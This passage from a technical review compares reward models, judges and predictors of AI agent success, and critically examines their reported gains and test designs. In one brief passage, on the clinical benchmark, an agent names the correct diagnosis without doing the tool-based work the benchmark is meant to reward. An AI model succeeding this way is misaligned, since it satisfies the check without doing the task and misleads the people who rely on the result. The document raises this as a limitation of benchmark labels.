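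The datasets differ in many ways, and the experiment can't show how much each difference matters. HelpSteer3 prompts average 565 tokens, while Anthropic Helpful prompts average 162. People labelled both of those datasets, but UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Part of the gap may reflect labellers' different views of which answer is better, and no preservation method could remove that part.

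Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) reported a more discouraging result in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*: under distribution shift, strong models often did worse than the weak models that supervised them. Their tests included image and text classification as well as preferences. Their remedy uses several weak supervisors and learns how to combine them while the strong model trains, without restricting the representations.

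Anchoring reduced the average gap on unseen datasets by 0.9 points, from 6.4 to 5.5, and the anchored student beat the ordinary one in 17 of the 24 comparisons. The gain on the training datasets was slightly larger, at 1.1 points. If anchoring worked mainly by protecting transferable features, it should have helped more on unseen data. The similar gains fit another explanation, that the anchor stops the student from copying its teacher's mistakes. Anchoring a model trained on the original labels would help to show which explanation is right.

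In one case, the anchored student did worse than both its teacher and the ordinary student. It scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, while the Qwen teacher, trained on HelpSteer3, and the ordinary student both scored 59.4%. A strong model trained on the original HelpSteer3 labels reached only 58.4%, so the preferences in HelpSteer3 itself seem to conflict with those in Anthropic Helpful.

CKA and CCA, two standard similarity measures, compare a trained model's representations with the original's. By these measures, training changed the middle and final layers most, and anchoring reduced the change. But less drift did not always mean better transfer. The weakest anchor tested did best. One 100 times stronger kept the representations closest to the original and gave lower accuracy. An even weaker anchor than those tested might do better still.

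The anchored models were also somewhat better at choosing the best answer. When the Llama models chose among four answers to UltraFeedback prompts, anchoring raised the share of correct choices by 2.2 percentage points, averaged over three training datasets. For the model trained on HelpSteer3, the share rose from 45.2% to 48.9%. Random guessing would give 25%.

### GRAM: learning to write answers before judging them

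A judge keeps the language-model head by design. In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained a judge in two stages. It outputs its verdict as a single token, "A" or "B", without written reasons.

The first stage uses no preference labels. The model learns to write both answers, one after the other, from the question alone:

L₁ = −ln π(y_a, y_b | x) = −ln π(y_a | x) − ln π(y_b | x, y_a)

The second term trains the model to predict one answer from the other. Wang and colleagues argue that this teaches the model how answers to the same question relate. When they removed the term, accuracy on RewardBench fell by 1.9 points.

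The second stage trains the model to predict the label, with label smoothing. If d is the logit of the correct label minus the logit of the wrong one, the loss is

L₂ = −ln σ(d) + εd

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss applied to logits. On its own, it keeps falling as d grows, so training would keep increasing the gap between the two labels' logits. The second term penalises a large d. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at d = ln 9, about 2.2, where the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%.

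All models were trained on 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The first stage used the same pairs without their labels. The experiments also included a scalar model with the text loss proposed by Yang and colleagues.

| Base model | Method | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar with text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
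| Llama-3.1-8B | Judge, labels only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar | 68.3 | 72.8 | 76.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Scalar with text loss | 65.6 | 71.2 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Judge, labels only | 65.3 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GRAM | 70.6 | 83.6 | 81.9 |

On every test, the text loss helped the 8-billion-parameter scalar model and hurt the 3-billion-parameter model. Its benefit is therefore less reliable than the original experiments suggested. The result may depend on the weight given to the text loss, the setting that Yang and colleagues found had the most influence on their method.

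The ordinary judge scored lower than the scalar model on Unified-Feedback but higher on the other two tests. This fits the hypothesis, since the judge does not need a new, randomly initialised head. The judge also reads both answers together, which is an advantage unrelated to representations.

Removing GRAM's first training stage lowered accuracy on RewardBench by 3.9 points, while removing label smoothing from the smaller model lowered it by 1.5 points. Wang and colleagues report that a model trained only in the first stage still ranked answers about as well, even though that stage contains no information about which answer is better. Much of the ability to judge must therefore have come from the instruction-tuned base model.

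A further experiment suggests that the first stage does more than preserve what the model already knew. Each judge learned to rank summaries from 5,000 labelled pairs. Without a first stage, accuracy was 56.5%. A first stage on 100,000 unlabelled pairs with all summaries removed raised it to 67.4%. Accuracy was 71.6% with a general mixture that included summaries, and 74.7% with summaries alone. Text from other domains thus added 10.9 points, and training on unlabelled summaries added up to 7.3 more. Unlabelled text from a new domain can help a judge there, but the domain is then no longer entirely unseen.

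### RM-OPD: combining specialists into one judge

GRAM learns from one general collection of preferences. Judging mathematics, code and safety calls for different skills, and training on all three together can improve one skill but weaken another. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate judge for each domain, then combines the three. These judges write reasons before giving a verdict.

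Each specialist learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for the correct verdict and a penalty for the wrong format. The combined judge, called the student, starts again from the base model. It writes its own judgement of a pair, and the specialist for that domain then assigns a probability to every token the student wrote. The training signal for a token is

a = ln(specialist's probability) − ln(student's probability)

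If the specialist gives a token 60% and the student gives it 30%, *a* is 0.69, and the update makes the token more likely. If the specialist gives it 10% and the student 40%, *a* is −1.39, and the update makes it less likely. This method gives a signal at each token, whereas the verdict reward gives one signal for a judgement of several thousand tokens. The method is called on-policy distillation because the student learns from a teacher's assessment of the student's own text.

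The method reweights the signal so that each domain counts equally, because judgements of mathematics are long and make up 63% of all tokens, compared with 22% for code and 15% for safety. Without the reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety. The specialists also see written criteria for their domain, such as checking each derivation in mathematics. The student doesn't see these criteria and has to learn them from the specialists' probabilities.

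The experiments used 74,086 preference pairs, divided almost equally among the domains. Mixed-domain training applied ordinary reinforcement learning to the same base models, using the same pairs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on 16 tests in the three domains. In the specialists' row, each specialist is tested only in its own domain.

| Judge | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
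|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.31 | 63.08 |
| Mixed-domain training | 71.45 | 72.72 |
| RM-OPD | 75.41 | 76.06 |
| Separate specialists | 77.41 | 75.11 |

These tests contain new questions from the training domains. Su and colleagues also tested the DeepSeek-based judges on other domains, using general chat and writing tasks. On the chat part of RM-Bench at normal difficulty, RM-OPD scored 60.98%, the base model 59.43% and mixed-domain training 58.14%. Mixed-domain training thus lowered accuracy on an unseen domain, as the distortion hypothesis predicts, but only by 1.3 points. RM-OPD's gain over the base model was similarly small.

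The results on writing, from a benchmark called RMB, depend on the format:

| Test | Mixed-domain training | RM-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing, best of several answers | 47.02 | 52.32 |
| Professional content, best of several answers | 45.95 | 52.70 |
| Creative writing, pairs | 67.72 | 64.96 |

In the first two tests, a judge gets credit only if it prefers the best answer to every other candidate. RM-OPD scored 5.3 points higher on creative writing in that format and 2.8 points lower in single comparisons. Both results could occur if its errors were concentrated in fewer sets of answers, but they don't establish a general advantage on writing.

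Experiments with fewer training domains test the effect on unseen domains more directly. The base model averaged 59.9% on four safety tests. After training on mathematics alone, the average fell to 56.3% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 56.1% with RM-OPD, so distillation did not protect an ability that the training data left out. The same training raised accuracy on code by about six points with either method. Distillation did help when training covered several domains. Adding safety data to mathematics and code lowered the average mathematics score by 3.0 points with mixed-domain training and by 1.0 with RM-OPD.

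RM-OPD does not penalise changes to representations, and Su and colleagues attribute its advantage to less interference between domains and more detailed supervision. Their result is only indirectly relevant to the hypothesis, because it shows that the training signal can affect how much one ability displaces another.

### Adding scores for separate attributes

More detailed labels are another way to improve a reward model's representations. Pairwise labels alone may not separate quality from length, as in the introduction's two-feature model, but some datasets also score each answer on attributes such as correctness and verbosity.

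*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) combines the two kinds of label in a model called SMORM, which has two heads on a shared representation. One head learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other learns to predict the attribute scores with a regression loss, which measures the difference between predicted and actual scores. The two heads can train on different prompts and answers, so a developer doesn't need attribute scores for every preference pair.

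If the attribute head has to predict correctness and verbosity separately, the shared representation must keep them apart. The pairwise head can then reward correctness alone, though it may not. The preference pairs also help the attribute head by supplying comparisons that attribute data lack. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports that a SMORM model with 7 billion parameters outperformed a baseline with 70 billion on the same multi-attribute dataset. Size can't explain that result, but the attribute scores give the model information that ordinary pairs don't contain.

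### Better representations or more data and computation

The methods differ in what they add to ordinary training, and this affects how far their gains count as evidence about representations.

| Method | Added information | Added computation |
|---|---|---|
| Text loss | None | Predicting the preferred answer |
| Anchoring | None | A frozen copy of the model, about 14% more training time |
| GRAM | None in the main comparison | A second pass through the data |
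| RM-OPD | Written criteria for the specialists | Training three specialists and scoring every token |
| SMORM | Attribute scores | A second head |

In the most direct ablation, Yang and colleagues computed the text loss on web pages, books and scientific papers instead of the preferred answers. Such text contains no preferences, so it can help mainly by preserving general language ability. With 400,000 pairs, it worked about as well as the preferred answers. With 40,000 pairs, it raised HHH-Alignment from 70.3% to 74.5%, half of the gain from preferred answers, and MT-Bench from 69.1% to 72.9%, almost the full gain. This is good evidence that preserving general language ability helps. The other half of the gain on HHH-Alignment seems to require text that resembles the answers the model will judge.

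Le and colleagues tested whether training less would work as well as anchoring. They tried stopping early, training half as many parameters, and penalising changes to the parameters instead of the representations. The table shows the percentage-point gains over the weak teacher for Llama students trained on HelpSteer3.

| Method | Gain on HelpSteer3 | Average gain on two unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
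| Ordinary training | 1.7 | 3.1 |
| Half as many adjustable parameters | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Penalty on parameter changes | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| Anchoring | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Confidence loss | −2.1 | 7.9 |

Every restriction improved transfer, and anchoring improved it most. The confidence loss (last row) encourages the student to favour its own predictions over its teacher's, without restricting the representations. It improved transfer almost as much as anchoring, which weakens the case that preserving the representations caused the improvement, though it lowered accuracy on HelpSteer3. Most of these controls also come from the setting where anchoring helped most.

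To test the representations themselves, Le and colleagues froze each trained model and fitted a new linear head to its representations, using the original HelpSteer3 labels. With anchored representations, the head scored 60.0% on Anthropic Helpful, compared with 55.1% after ordinary training and 59.0% after training with the confidence loss. On UltraFeedback, the three scores were within a point of each other. The comparison leaves out the original language model, so it doesn't show whether anchoring preserved information that ordinary training destroyed (if the original would also score about 60%) or the anchored student learned something new (if the original would score lower).

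Extra computation could still explain the gains from GRAM and RM-OPD. GRAM's first stage adds no new pairs, but GRAM passes through the data twice, while the judge trained on labels alone passes through it once. A fairer comparison would give that judge two passes through the labelled pairs. RM-OPD trains three specialists before it trains the final judge, and its comparison with mixed-domain training matches the data and the base model but not the total computation. RM-OPD also uses written criteria, which mixed-domain training did not have. These criteria raised average accuracy on 12 of the tests by 1.7 points, about half of RM-OPD's 3.3-point lead over mixed-domain training on those tests.

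## Predicting the success of AI agents from text, code and graphs

Judges and reward models score an answer that already exists. Running AI agents is expensive, so developers would like a score before running them. An agent workflow is a program that makes several calls to language models, each with its own instructions, and passes the output of some calls to others. Testing a six-call workflow on 500 tasks takes 3,000 calls, and automated design methods compare many workflows. A performance predictor is an evaluator that estimates whether a workflow will solve a task from a description of both, so developers can run only the most promising workflows.

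### What the text and the connections each leave out

Suppose a workflow has four calls. Three have the instruction "Solve the problem", and the fourth has "Report the most common answer you receive". In the parallel version, the three solvers work separately and each sends its answer to the reporter. In the chain version, the first solver sends its answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the reporter.

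Suppose also that a solver working alone is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, and that any solver given an answer keeps it. At least two of the three parallel solvers are right in 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of cases, so the parallel version succeeds at least that often. The chain succeeds in 70% of cases. Both versions contain the same text, so a predictor that receives only the instructions must give them the same score.

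The connections alone aren't enough either. Changing the reporter's instruction to "Report the longest answer you receive" changes the success rate but not the diagram. Some information appears only in the code. *Multi-View Encoders for Performance Prediction in LLM-Based Agentic Workflows* (Trirat, Jeong and Hwang, 2025) describes a coding workflow that writes a program, reviews it, tests it and revises it only if the test fails. A diagram of the calls would omit that condition.

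### How a graph neural network tells two workflows apart

A graph neural network gives each node (here, each call) a vector and repeatedly updates it using the vectors of connected nodes. Real networks multiply the vectors by learned matrices, but this simplified example uses single numbers and addition. Each solver starts with 1 and the reporter with 0. In each update, a node adds the numbers of the nodes that send it their output.

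| Version | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Reporter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel, one update | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chain, one update | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Parallel, two updates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.25 |
| Chain, two updates | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.75 |

The averages are equal after one update but differ after the second, because each update carries information one connection further. A two-layer network makes two updates, so in a chain of six calls, the last node's vector contains no information about the first three.

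### Agentic Predictor, step by step

Agentic Predictor, a system by Trirat and colleagues, builds three graphs of a workflow. The graphs have the same nodes and connections, but their nodes hold different information. In the prompt graph, each node holds an encoding of the instructions for its call. In the code graph, it holds an encoding of the function that makes the call. In the operator graph, it holds the type of operation, such as generating code or running a test, and its definition.

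A separate two-layer network processes each graph, which gives every node three vectors, one from each graph. An attention step then mixes each of a node's vectors with the other two in learned proportions. A second step computes a weighted sum of the three vectors, using weights that add up to 1 and can differ from node to node. With weights of 0.2 for the prompt, 0.7 for the code and 0.1 for the operator, the sum would depend mostly on the code. Pooling the node vectors then gives one vector for the graph.

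Two more encoders process the complete instruction text and code without dividing them into nodes. The text encoder reads only the first 256 tokens, so it can miss most of a long set of instructions, while the code encoder accepts up to 8,192. A small network merges the graph, text and code vectors into one vector, Z. The prediction head takes Z and an encoding of the task, and outputs the probability that the workflow will solve the task. It trains on records of which workflows solved which tasks.

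Such records are expensive, so an optional first stage trains the encoders without them. One part of its loss requires small decoders to reconstruct the input encodings. The other part teaches the encoders which graph, text and code belong together. If s(i, k) is the similarity between the graph vector of workflow i and the code vector of workflow k, the loss for workflow i is

−ln [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ)]

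The sum runs over the workflows in a batch, and τ is a constant. For a batch of 32, a model that cannot match the workflows has a loss of ln 32, about 3.5, and the loss approaches zero as the correct match scores increasingly higher than the others. When only 10% of the training data had labels, Agentic Predictor with this stage stayed above 73% accuracy, while the other predictors fell to around 70%. The unlabelled data came from the same domains and design frameworks as the test data, so this experiment tested performance with scarce labels, not on unfamiliar workflows.

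### A test on known workflows and known tasks

The data come from FLORA-Bench, a public benchmark of workflows with recorded outcomes on code, mathematics and general reasoning tasks. Two automated design frameworks, G-Designer and AFlow, produced the workflows. Trirat and colleagues split the records at random into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

This random split makes the test easier than it sounds. The reasoning part contains 189 G-Designer workflows and 2,400 tasks, with one record for each of the 453,600 pairs. Practically every workflow and task in the test set therefore also appears in training, and only the pairing is new. A predictor could do well by learning how hard each task is and how good each workflow is on average, without learning why one design works better than another.

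The comparison includes graph predictors from the work that introduced FLORA-Bench. These use a single graph with the instructions at its nodes, so they receive text even though their structure is "graph-only". Accuracy is the share of correct predictions. Utility is the share of the predictor's top-ranked workflows that are actually among the best. The table shows averages over the three domains and both frameworks.

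| Predictor | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network without a graph | 74.81% | 72.46% |
| Most accurate single-graph predictor (GAT) | 78.36% | 72.27% |
| Single-graph predictor with the best utility (Dir-GNN) | 78.05% | 73.54% |
| Agentic Predictor | 79.97% | 76.33% |

The reported accuracy improvement of up to 6.90% is measured against the simple network. The gain over the best single-graph predictor is 1.6 percentage points.

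Some of that gain depends on the choice of graph network. Trirat and colleagues tried five types in their system on the AFlow data and concluded that the improvement doesn't come from any particular one. But compared with a single-graph predictor of the same type, their system was more accurate by 2.2 points with Dir-GNN, 1.8 with GCN (the default) and 0.7 with GCN-II, and less accurate by 0.1 points with the graph transformer and 0.5 with GAT. The average gain is 0.8 points.

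### Which inputs the predictor needs

Another experiment on the AFlow data removed some of the inputs. "Graph" means all three graphs, including the text and code at their nodes, and "text" and "code" mean the separate encodings of the whole workflow.

| Inputs | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 74.84% | 69.94% |
| Code | 80.31% | 78.56% |
| Graph | 83.53% | 78.75% |
| Graph and text | 75.87% | 71.01% |
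| Graph and code | 82.15% | 76.76% |
| Text and code | 70.82% | 65.72% |
| All three | 84.38% | 81.88% |

The graph is the most useful single input, and text without connections is the least useful, as the four-call example would suggest. Removing any of the three inputs lowers the scores, so Trirat and colleagues conclude that the inputs complement each other. But adding text to the graph alone lowered accuracy by almost eight points, even though an extra input can't remove information. On reasoning tasks, code alone gave 83.19% and code with text gave 54.17%. Such large drops suggest that training sometimes fails with certain combinations. If so, the table is weak evidence about the value of each input. Using all three inputs instead of the graph alone raised accuracy by only 0.9 points, though it raised utility by 3.1.

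The three separate graphs also contribute little. Replacing them with one graph lowered accuracy from 83.53% to 82.70% and left utility almost unchanged.

### New frameworks and new domains

Two other tests use data that differ more from the training data. In the first, the predictor trains on workflows from one framework and is tested on workflows from the other. In the second, it trains on one domain and is tested on another, and the table gives the average over all six combinations of training and test domains.

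| Test | Agentic Predictor | Best single-graph predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 79.97% | 78.36% |
| Train on AFlow, test on G-Designer | 62.05% | 59.52% |
| Train on G-Designer, test on AFlow | 62.87% | 61.10% |
| Train on one domain, test on another | 58.27% | 51.00% |

Agentic Predictor still leads, and Trirat and colleagues describe its performance as strong, but changing the framework lowered its score by a large margin, between 13 and 22 points. When trained and tested on the same framework, it scored 75.6% on G-Designer and 84.4% on AFlow.

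Even 58% may overstate what carries over to a new domain. Two single-graph predictors with different architectures both scored exactly 33.42% when trained on reasoning and tested on mathematics. This would happen if both always predicted success or both always predicted failure. If so, always predicting the opposite would score 66.58%, higher than Agentic Predictor's 62.90% with the same training and test domains.

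On a sample resembling its training data, Agentic Predictor predicted success with 84.97% accuracy, compared with 62.86% for GPT-4.1 given five examples in its prompt. On an unfamiliar framework, Agentic Predictor did only about as well as GPT-4.1 had on the first sample, although the two figures come from different test items. Agentic Predictor is also far faster, taking 0.054 milliseconds per prediction, while GPT-4.1 takes over two seconds.

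Trirat and colleagues also ran AFlow's workflow search with predicted outcomes in place of real runs. On the five benchmarks used to train the predictors, the chosen workflows averaged 84.3% with Agentic Predictor, 87.1% with real runs and 68.1% with random scores, so Agentic Predictor achieved most of the gain that real runs achieved over random scores.

Trirat and colleagues then used a predictor trained on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, for two other question-answering benchmarks. On DROP, the resulting workflow scored 86.25%, compared with 80.42% for one found using random scores. On HotpotQA, the workflow scored 13.37%, compared with 16.86% for random scores and 69.94% for real runs. They call the HotpotQA result "broadly comparable" to the baselines. It is comparable to the other predictors' results, but those predictors also failed on HotpotQA, so the similarity isn't evidence of transfer.

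### A reward model for communication graphs

The reward model in Suwannapichat, Changaival and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design*, has a different use. A generator called ARG-Designer draws a new graph of agents for each question, and the reward model trains it to prefer graphs that are both successful and small. The training label for a graph is

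0.6 × success + 0.3 × saving in agents + 0.1 × saving in connections

Success is 1 or 0, and the savings range from 0 for the largest permitted graph to 1. A failed graph can never outrank a successful one. With a limit of four agents, a graph of three agents and two connections gets 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8 if it succeeds and 0.2 if it fails. A successful graph of four agents with all six possible connections gets 0.6.

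Each node's input combines an embedding of the agent's role, an embedding of the question and five structural features: the number of agents, the number of connections, the node's place in the order of generation, and its numbers of incoming and outgoing connections. Two GraphSAGE layers process the graph by combining each node's vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors. The model then averages the node vectors and computes a score. It learns from pairs of graphs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

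In 80% to 90% of the training pairs, both graphs succeed, so the label depends only on their size. Suwannapichat and colleagues give these pairs a tenth of the normal weight, but they still carry 29% to 47% of the total weight. Since the input includes the number of agents and connections, the model can rank these pairs correctly by comparing those numbers.

Suwannapichat and colleagues state that the model can handle agent roles absent from its training data. The design supports this in the narrow sense that the reward model can score any role that has a text description, whereas ARG-Designer chooses from a fixed list of roles and needs retraining when the list grows. But the score for a new role may be wrong. "Statistician" may have an embedding close to "mathematician" and get a sensible score, while an agent instructed to reject every answer may have an embedding close to "critic" and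 get a score that is too high. The experiments don't test the claim, because they trained one reward model on all six benchmarks together and held out no roles.

The trained generator used 20.5% fewer tokens than ARG-Designer and had an average accuracy of 87.80%, compared with ARG-Designer's 87.55%, so the smaller graphs were good enough for these benchmarks. However, a simple preference for small graphs could also have saved tokens, and the reported results include no accuracy figure for the reward model itself. They therefore don't show how well the reward model predicts success.

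### Spreading known rewards to similar questions

The nodes of a graph can also be past attempts at different questions. *MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a developer can check the answers to only some of the training questions. A language model writes eight attempts at each checked question. The graph connects each question to its attempts' reasoning, each piece of reasoning to its final answer, and each question to the seven most similar ones. A graph neural network learns from the checked attempts to predict whether an attempt is correct. When the policy later answers an unchecked question, the system attaches that question to the graph and uses the network's prediction as the reward.

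In one example, the question is how many days 12 pints of juice will last at 3 cups a day. Each of its seven neighbours had between zero and five correct attempts out of eight. The network still gave this question's five correct attempts scores of at least 0.58 and its three wrong ones at most 0.05, so it wasn't simply copying the neighbours' average.

The main test splits questions from the same datasets at random. The network's accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 77.5% for a vote among the nearest neighbours and 73.5% for a network without a graph. But calling every attempt wrong would have scored about 76%, because the accuracy, precision and recall that Luo and colleagues report for similar validation data imply that only about 24% of the attempts were correct.

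AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation of successes from failures gives 1, however rare success is. MemReward's AUROC was 0.917 on the validation data.

AUROC can also mislead when it pools attempts at different questions. Suppose seven of eight attempts at an easy question are correct, but only one of eight at a hard question is. An evaluator that gives every attempt at the easy question 0.8 and every attempt at the hard one 0.2 has an AUROC of 0.875, but it can't tell a correct attempt from an incorrect one at the same question. Policy training requires that ability. Luo and colleagues train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the attempts at each question with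 one another. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the only remaining training signal from that question is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

The table shows the trained policies' average scores on ten benchmarks.

| Rewards used in training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards for 20% of questions, others unused | 62.72 | 75.67 |
| True rewards for 20%, predicted rewards for the others | 68.10 | 77.02 |
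| True rewards for 20%, random rewards for the others | 67.09 | Not tested |
| True rewards for all questions | 70.47 | 79.12 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise that the larger policy reached 97.3% of the score achieved with full supervision. It reached 95.6% without any predicted rewards, so the predictions closed 39% of the remaining gap. For the smaller policy, they closed 69%.

The row with random rewards comes from a robustness test in which Luo and colleagues reversed each predicted reward with a chosen probability. At 50%, the predicted rewards carry no information about the answer, yet the smaller policy kept 4.4 of its 5.4 points of improvement. Luo and colleagues credit the true rewards, which keep training moving in the right direction, and the comparison within groups, which limits the effect of isolated mistakes. But the result also means that most of the improvement didn't depend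 on correct predictions and may have come from training on a wider range of questions.

Transfer between domains was much better than for Agentic Predictor. A network trained only on question answering predicted mathematical rewards with 84.39% accuracy, and one trained only on mathematics reached 82.48% on question answering. Without the graph, accuracy was 71.44% and 75.13%, respectively. One possible reason for the good transfer is that the same language model wrote all the attempts under the same formatting rules. Only about 35% of its first attempts at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, counted as correct, while the trained policies scored about 93%. Many early attempts may have failed because of formatting errors rather than mathematical ones, and formatting errors look similar in every domain.

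### Runs of unseen models and unseen benchmarks

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested one evaluator, Precog-RM, on both new models and new benchmarks. Precog-RM scores a run from the agent's actions and the environment's responses, so it needs at least part of the run. A fixed text encoder turns each action and response into a vector. A small transformer, the only trained part, combines these vectors into a single vector z for the run.

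For each new task, Precog-RM needs a few runs with known outcomes, usually four successes and four failures. It averages the vectors of the successes into one point and those of the failures into another. If z lies at distance d₁ from the success point and d₀ from the failure point, the estimated probability of success is

exp(−d₁) / (exp(−d₁) + exp(−d₀))

A run at distance 1 from the success point and 2 from the failure point gets a 73% predicted chance of success. Training simulates this prediction 10,000 times, each time picking a task, building the two points from some of its runs and adjusting the transformer to classify other runs of that task correctly.

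The runs came from three benchmarks (customer service, function calling and clinical diagnosis) and three language models. Gill and colleagues held out a third of the tasks and calculated AUROC separately for each task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't raise it. The table shows averages across the benchmarks, and all scores are for held-out tasks.

| Model whose runs are scored | Trained on one other model | Trained on both other models | Trained on the same model |
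|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.772 | 0.801 | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.817 | 0.868 | 0.886 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.795 | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| Average | 0.795 | 0.835 | 0.858 |

Adding a second training model closed nearly two thirds of the gap between unseen and familiar models. Gill and colleagues attribute this entirely to the variety of models, because all three attempted the same tasks. But training used only tasks with enough successes and enough failures, and which tasks qualify differs between models, so the second model may also have added usable tasks.

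On a benchmark absent from training, Precog-RM's AUROC fell to or below that of an untrained encoder, however many other benchmarks the training included. The untrained encoder has random weights but does better than guessing, because the fixed text vectors and the labelled runs already separate some successes from failures. Training on other benchmarks didn't improve this separation and sometimes removed useful information. A transformer trained on all three benchmarks matched the three models trained on one benchmark each, so it was large enough to learn several domains.

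In Gill and colleagues' tests, the ability to recognise a failing run carried over to new models, but the benchmark test showed that it was specific to each kind of work. Testing only on new models would have made the ability look general. Success on one split is therefore evidence only about that kind of change. Judges trained on weaker models' answers kept most of their accuracy on stronger models' answers, but this is little evidence of how they would perform on a new kind of task. MemReward's test changed the subject but kept the same answering model and format, so its result is limited in the same way.

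### Benchmark success as a substitute for usefulness

All four evaluators learn mainly from a benchmark's record of success or failure. Trirat and colleagues acknowledge that this label can miss finer differences in how workflows behave. A workflow that solves a task in one call gets the same label as one that needs ten. Suwannapichat and colleagues add the number of agents to the label, but this is only a rough measure of token use, because two agents that write long messages can use more tokens than three that write short ones.

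An agent can also succeed without doing the work properly. In the clinical benchmark, an agent can often name the correct diagnosis from general knowledge, without using the tools for examining the patient. This counts as a success, although a hospital would not want an agent that works this way. Gill and colleagues kept only the tasks on which agents did worse without tools. This makes the success label more informative, but an agent can still guess the right diagnosis in an individual run.

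They also excluded tasks on which a model's first ten runs all succeeded or all failed. This matters little for GRPO, because uniform outcomes provide no training signal, but it leaves out a case that is important to someone deciding whether to rely on an agent. If an agent has failed every attempt at a task, there are no successful runs from which to calculate the success point, so Precog-RM can't score the next attempt unless another model has solved the task.

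## Computing rewards from objects and their attributes

The predictors of agent success learned from records of past runs, and two of them did much worse on a new kind of work. In *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ask whether a good description of the current state could replace such training. In their method, StateFactory, a language model lists the objects in the current state with their attributes and puts the goal in the same form. StateFactory then uses a fixed rule to compute the reward as the similarity between the two lists, whereas the graph encoders in those predictors learn how to read a structure from labelled examples.

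### From an observation to a reward

The experiments use text environments, where the agent receives a short message after each action, such as "You pick up the potato 1 from the countertop 3." StateFactory then prompts a language model, gpt-oss-20b, three times:

1. The model lists the objects in the message and gives each one attributes, such as location or temperature. Objects that are out of sight keep their last known attributes.
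2. It removes facts that don't matter for the task.
3. It writes or updates the goal as objects with attributes. "A mug" can become "mug 1" once the agent has found one. The prompt restricts the goal to what must be true at the moment of success.

The rest is arithmetic. A text encoder, a small pretrained network called all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each phrase into a vector. The similarity of two phrases, sim, is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The match between a goal object and an object in the current state is

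sim(goal name, state name) × average of sim(goal value, state value)

The method averages over the goal object's attributes, matching each one to the state attribute with the most similar label, so "place" can match "location". Each goal object gets the score of its best match, and the reward is the average of these scores over all goal objects.

Suppose the goal is a clean mug in the cupboard. This goal has one object, the mug, with two attributes, cleanliness and location. The similarities below are illustrative and don't come from a real encoder. The names match exactly, so the first factor is 1.

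| State | Cleanliness | Location | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty mug on the table | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Clean mug beside the sink | 1 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| Clean mug in the cupboard | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A clean plate already in the cupboard has the right attributes, but if "plate" and "mug" have a similarity of 0.3, it scores only 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, so the dirty mug remains the best match. At a similarity of 0.5, the plate would be the best match.

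A state can also be more similar to the goal but leave more work to do. If the agent puts the dirty mug straight into the cupboard, the reward is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. That is higher than the reward when the clean mug is beside the sink, although the agent now has to take the mug out, wash it and put it back.

### EPIC distance

Two reward functions can give different numbers everywhere and still favour the same behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, therefore introduced a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) distance. It ignores three changes that leave the best policy the same:

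- Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies every run's total by that constant.
- Adding a constant to all rewards changes the totals of equally long runs by the same amount.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ assigns any number to each state, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards.

A run through the states s₀, s₁ and s₂ shows why shaping is harmless. The discounted total of the added terms is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), because the Φ(s₁) terms cancel. As the run gets longer, the first remaining term shrinks towards zero, and the other depends only on the starting state, which the policy can't change.

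EPIC first removes any shaping, then computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions:

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. In the mug example, if the true rewards are 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the correlation is 0.995 and the distance is about 0.05.

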